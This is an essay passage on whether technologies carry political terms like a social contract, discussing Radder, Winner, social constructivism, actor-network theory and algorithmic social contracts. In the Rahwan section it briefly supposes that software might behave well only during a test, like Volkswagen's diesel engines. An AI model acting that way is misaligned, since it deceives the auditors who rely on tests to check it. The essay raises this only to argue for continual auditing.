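In *Why Technologies Are Inherently Normative*, the Dutch philosopher Hans Radder starts from the fact that a technology keeps working only if the people around it behave in certain ways, so he does not need to find a value inside the technology itself. Contact lenses work for people who clean them properly and keep out dust, and they depend on trained opticians and on factories that make the cleaning fluid. They do not work reliably for small children or people with dirty jobs. A nuclear reactor needs a steady supply of fuel, disciplined staff and protection from saboteurs, and people must guard its waste for longer than Radder thinks they can. A technology needs these rules, which are very like the terms of a contract. Radder describes them as a price, which he says he chooses to pay for contact lenses but is forced to accept for nuclear power.

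Pitt could reply that such rules are conditional. People should clean their lenses if they want them to work, and that desire belongs to the people, not the lenses. This is a good answer for lenses, but the neighbour of a reactor has to live with the fences and guards whether or not she wants its electricity. The neutral view is more convincing for a tool that one person can pick up and put down than for a system that many people share. The essay *On Guns and other Devices* makes this distinction about Pitt's own example. A gun may be a neutral tool in one person's hand, but a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

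Pitt also looks for values, while Winner defines politics in terms of power and authority. We can find out how high a bridge is, how tall the buses are and who travels by bus without seeing a value in the bridge. Pitt is right that a bridge decides nothing and deserves no blame, but Winner's argument does not require a bridge to do either. People can also dodge responsibility by insisting that technology is neutral. Miller's example is Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who told the Nuremberg court that he had dealt only with technical matters. Speer later wrote that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task".

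### What users make of a design

Miller carried a rifle for about three years of military service and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and remembered that carrying a gun as a teenager felt like becoming a superhero. In the 1980s the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker built a theory on differences like this one, which they called the social construction of technology. Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century. Athletic young men saw it as a daring machine for showing off, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous.

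Pinch and Bijker thought that each group's description of the bicycle was correct for that group, and that for a time there was no single bicycle for them to be right or wrong about. They called this interpretive flexibility. Brey explains in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that it covers whether and how a device works, as well as what it is good for. Groups with an interest in the device argue and bargain until they settle on one interpretation, and Pinch and Bijker called this settlement closure. Researchers who follow this approach strictly avoid saying what a technology is really like, and they explain its success by the agreement among the groups, never by its properties.

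If they are right, citizens cannot tell the terms of a contract from a design, because users determine those terms later. Several of the cases support this. Aerospace firms and small job shops bought the same kind of machine tool and divided the work quite differently. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits after the state made risk scores compulsory. Smart Check's bias reversed between its two trials, and nobody had predicted that from the design.

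Latour objected that the social constructivists explained everything through people and their interpretations and nothing through things. In actor-network theory, which he developed with Michel Callon and John Law, people, machines and natural forces can all help to explain why an arrangement holds together. Latour's example was a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their keys at the desk. Asking them does little, and a sign helps a bit more. Once the manager attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, most guests are glad to hand it in. The manager's power over them comes from the combination of the request, the sign, the weight and the guests' dislike of bulging pockets, and if the weight is removed, the keys start to disappear again.

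On this view, power lies in the associations between Moses, his bridges, the buses, the laws, the wages and everything else, rather than belonging simply to Moses or his bridges. Winner could accept much of this, since he counted rules and organisations as part of a technical system. But this view makes it harder to examine a system in advance than his phrase "building that system in a particular form" suggests. Citizens would need to know who will run the system and what it will connect to, and to re-examine it whenever either changed.

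Winner replied to the constructivists in a lecture to philosophers of technology, published in 1993. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, he praised their careful evidence and their questioning of the line between the social and the technical. But he complained that they studied how a technology came about and then lost interest in what it did to people. They also followed the "relevant" groups, those with a part in shaping the design, which left out people who were affected by the technology but had no part in shaping it. A study of this kind on the tomato harvester would include the university, the growers and the canners, and could easily miss the braceros.

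Winner also argued that studying the bargaining between groups could miss deeper causes, such as a culture's general faith in machines. He thought the constructivists' refusal to judge the outcome was itself a political stance, because it treated injustice with "precision equanimity". He concluded that they had opened the black box and found it "remarkably hollow".

Brey thinks Winner's complaints were mostly accurate when he made them, but most of them show a narrow field of study rather than a faulty method. A historian who wants to explain why the safety bicycle won does not have to study its later effects on cyclists. Only the complaint about deeper causes concerns whether the explanations are good enough. Some constructivists have since begun to study consequences too.

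Winner and his critics disagree less about what citizens should do than their dispute suggests. Closure resembles Winner's claim that choices harden early, and if bargaining between groups settles a design, it matters a great deal which groups take part. Where the two sides differ, the evidence favours a middle position. Radder points out that critics of Winner, including Joerges and Woolgar on the bridges, often assume that a technology must have either the same effect everywhere or no effect of its own. Most technologies fall in between. Virginia's risk score, for example, influenced judges without binding them.

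### Later uses of the phrase

Several recent writers have applied the idea of a social contract to algorithms, usually in a different sense from Winner's. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan proposed an "algorithmic social contract", a pact between people with different interests that machines carry out. Engineers speak of a human in the loop, such as a pilot who watches an autopilot. That is enough when everyone wants the same thing, such as a safe landing. But software that controls millions of driverless cars has to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, and Rahwan thinks society as a whole has to decide how.

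In his scheme, people would first agree on the terms. He suggests several ways to discover what people want, including an online survey about car accidents that had collected over 30 million decisions. Engineers would then write the terms into the system, and auditors would keep checking that it followed them after it was in use, because software might behave well only during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did.

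Winner's contract runs in the opposite direction from Rahwan's, since somebody builds the system and the terms follow from its form. Rahwan's version is more hopeful, and his continual checking is a good answer to the problem that users remake a design. But it needs values that engineers can measure, and it is mainly about how a system should behave, so it gives little attention to whether to have the system at all. Rahwan also mentions that smartphones and the internet changed what people think about privacy. If a technology can change the wishes it is supposed to satisfy, a survey taken afterwards will partly measure the technology's effect.

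Chung and Schiff use the contract to judge how governments use AI and how well they control it. They take five theories, those of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and find that current practice falls short of each. They also find that none of the five is sufficient alone, partly because all of them were written with states in mind and private companies now run much of the technology. So they take one requirement from each. Robodebt was far simpler than AI, but it shows how the list works:

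| Source | Requirement | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A named authority answers in law for the system | The welfare department did, but the scheme ran for over four years before a court found it unlawful |
| Locke | Officials can reverse decisions that affect people's rights | A tribunal could, one debt at a time |
| Rousseau | The people affected help to make the rules | They had no part, and Parliament had not voted for the change either |
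| Rawls | Someone tests the results for fairness and corrects them | The department kept a method that tended to overcharge people with uneven earnings |
| Nozick | People have a practical alternative | Anyone who needed the benefit had none |

The list makes faults quick to find. It is less useful when its requirements conflict, as they easily could, since Rawls wanted institutions to improve the position of the worst off and Nozick thought taxing people for this purpose was like forced labour. The main difference from Winner is that this contract is separate from the technology and serves as a standard for the government that uses it. Winner thought the technology came with its own terms, even if a government followed every proper procedure in adopting it.

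In *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, the political scientist José Marichal (2025) describes a bargain between users and technology companies. The internet offers more than anyone can sort through, so people give up their "curational autonomy", or choosing for themselves what to read and watch. In return they get relief from the "anxiety of choice", and the companies get their data. Marichal worries that this bargain makes people more predictable and that they lose the habit of dealing with those who see things differently.

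Marichal explains what people gain from these arrangements and why they put up with them, which Winner mostly leaves out. Marichal's version is also the most open to Hume's objection, since it concedes that no one signs and treats continued use as a sign that people are content. Leaving YouTube is easier than leaving a country, but consent also requires knowing the terms. Marichal told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Become an Algorithmic Problem*, that Netflix sorts its users into something like 2,000 groups without telling them who else is in their group or why. Marichal also granted that the comparison is imperfect because Facebook is not a state. The contract is between one customer and one company, so it leaves out people who never use the service but live among those who do. Winner's story of the walker and the driver suggests that these people were his first concern.

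In *Why the Social Contract Must Become the Technosocial Contract* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Tom Philbeck counts technologies themselves among the parties to the agreement. That stretches the word "party" too far, because a party to a contract can make a promise and be held responsible for breaking it. In Winner's account, a machine's design sets terms for people, but the machine is not a party to the contract.

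### A law or a constitution

Rahwan remarks that his scheme would look more like public feedback on legislation than like a pilot correcting a plane. Winner also compared technologies to laws, and for a single decision that works better than comparing them to a contract. A law applies to people who voted against it, to children and to visitors, and nobody has to pretend that each of them agreed. Legislators publish and debate the text beforehand, and they can repeal the law. The comparison also shows what was missing in Amsterdam, where nobody asked the elected councillors to vote on the pilot project before it began.

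The comparison is imperfect. McCormick had no authority to make laws for his moulders, although Winner would say that this is the trouble with letting owners make such decisions alone. People can also disobey a law, and officials can make exceptions to it. The police can wave a fire engine through a road closed to lorries, but they cannot get it under a nine-foot bridge.

"Constitution" suits the combined effect of many systems, which is how Winner used it, but it is too grand a word for a single one, such as a tomato harvester or an exam formula. He made the comparison with the American constitution, but Britain's is a closer match because it has no founding document and grew over centuries out of statutes, court rulings and custom. Nobody signed it either, and people still argue about whether its arrangements are fair and sometimes change them. Hume thought newcomers had to conform to the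 established constitution, but he allowed that every human institution needs some innovation.

The contract comparison takes account of people who have no vote, whom the other two can leave out. A majority can pass a valid law that treats outsiders badly. The braceros were foreigners, many of the English pupils were still 17 when Ofqual wrote its formula, and some of the migrants whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could not vote in Dutch national elections. All of them count if we ask whether everyone who had to live with the terms could reasonably accept them, but not if we ask only whether the citizens approved. Winner's wording, which is about citizens, is narrower here than the tradition he borrowed from.
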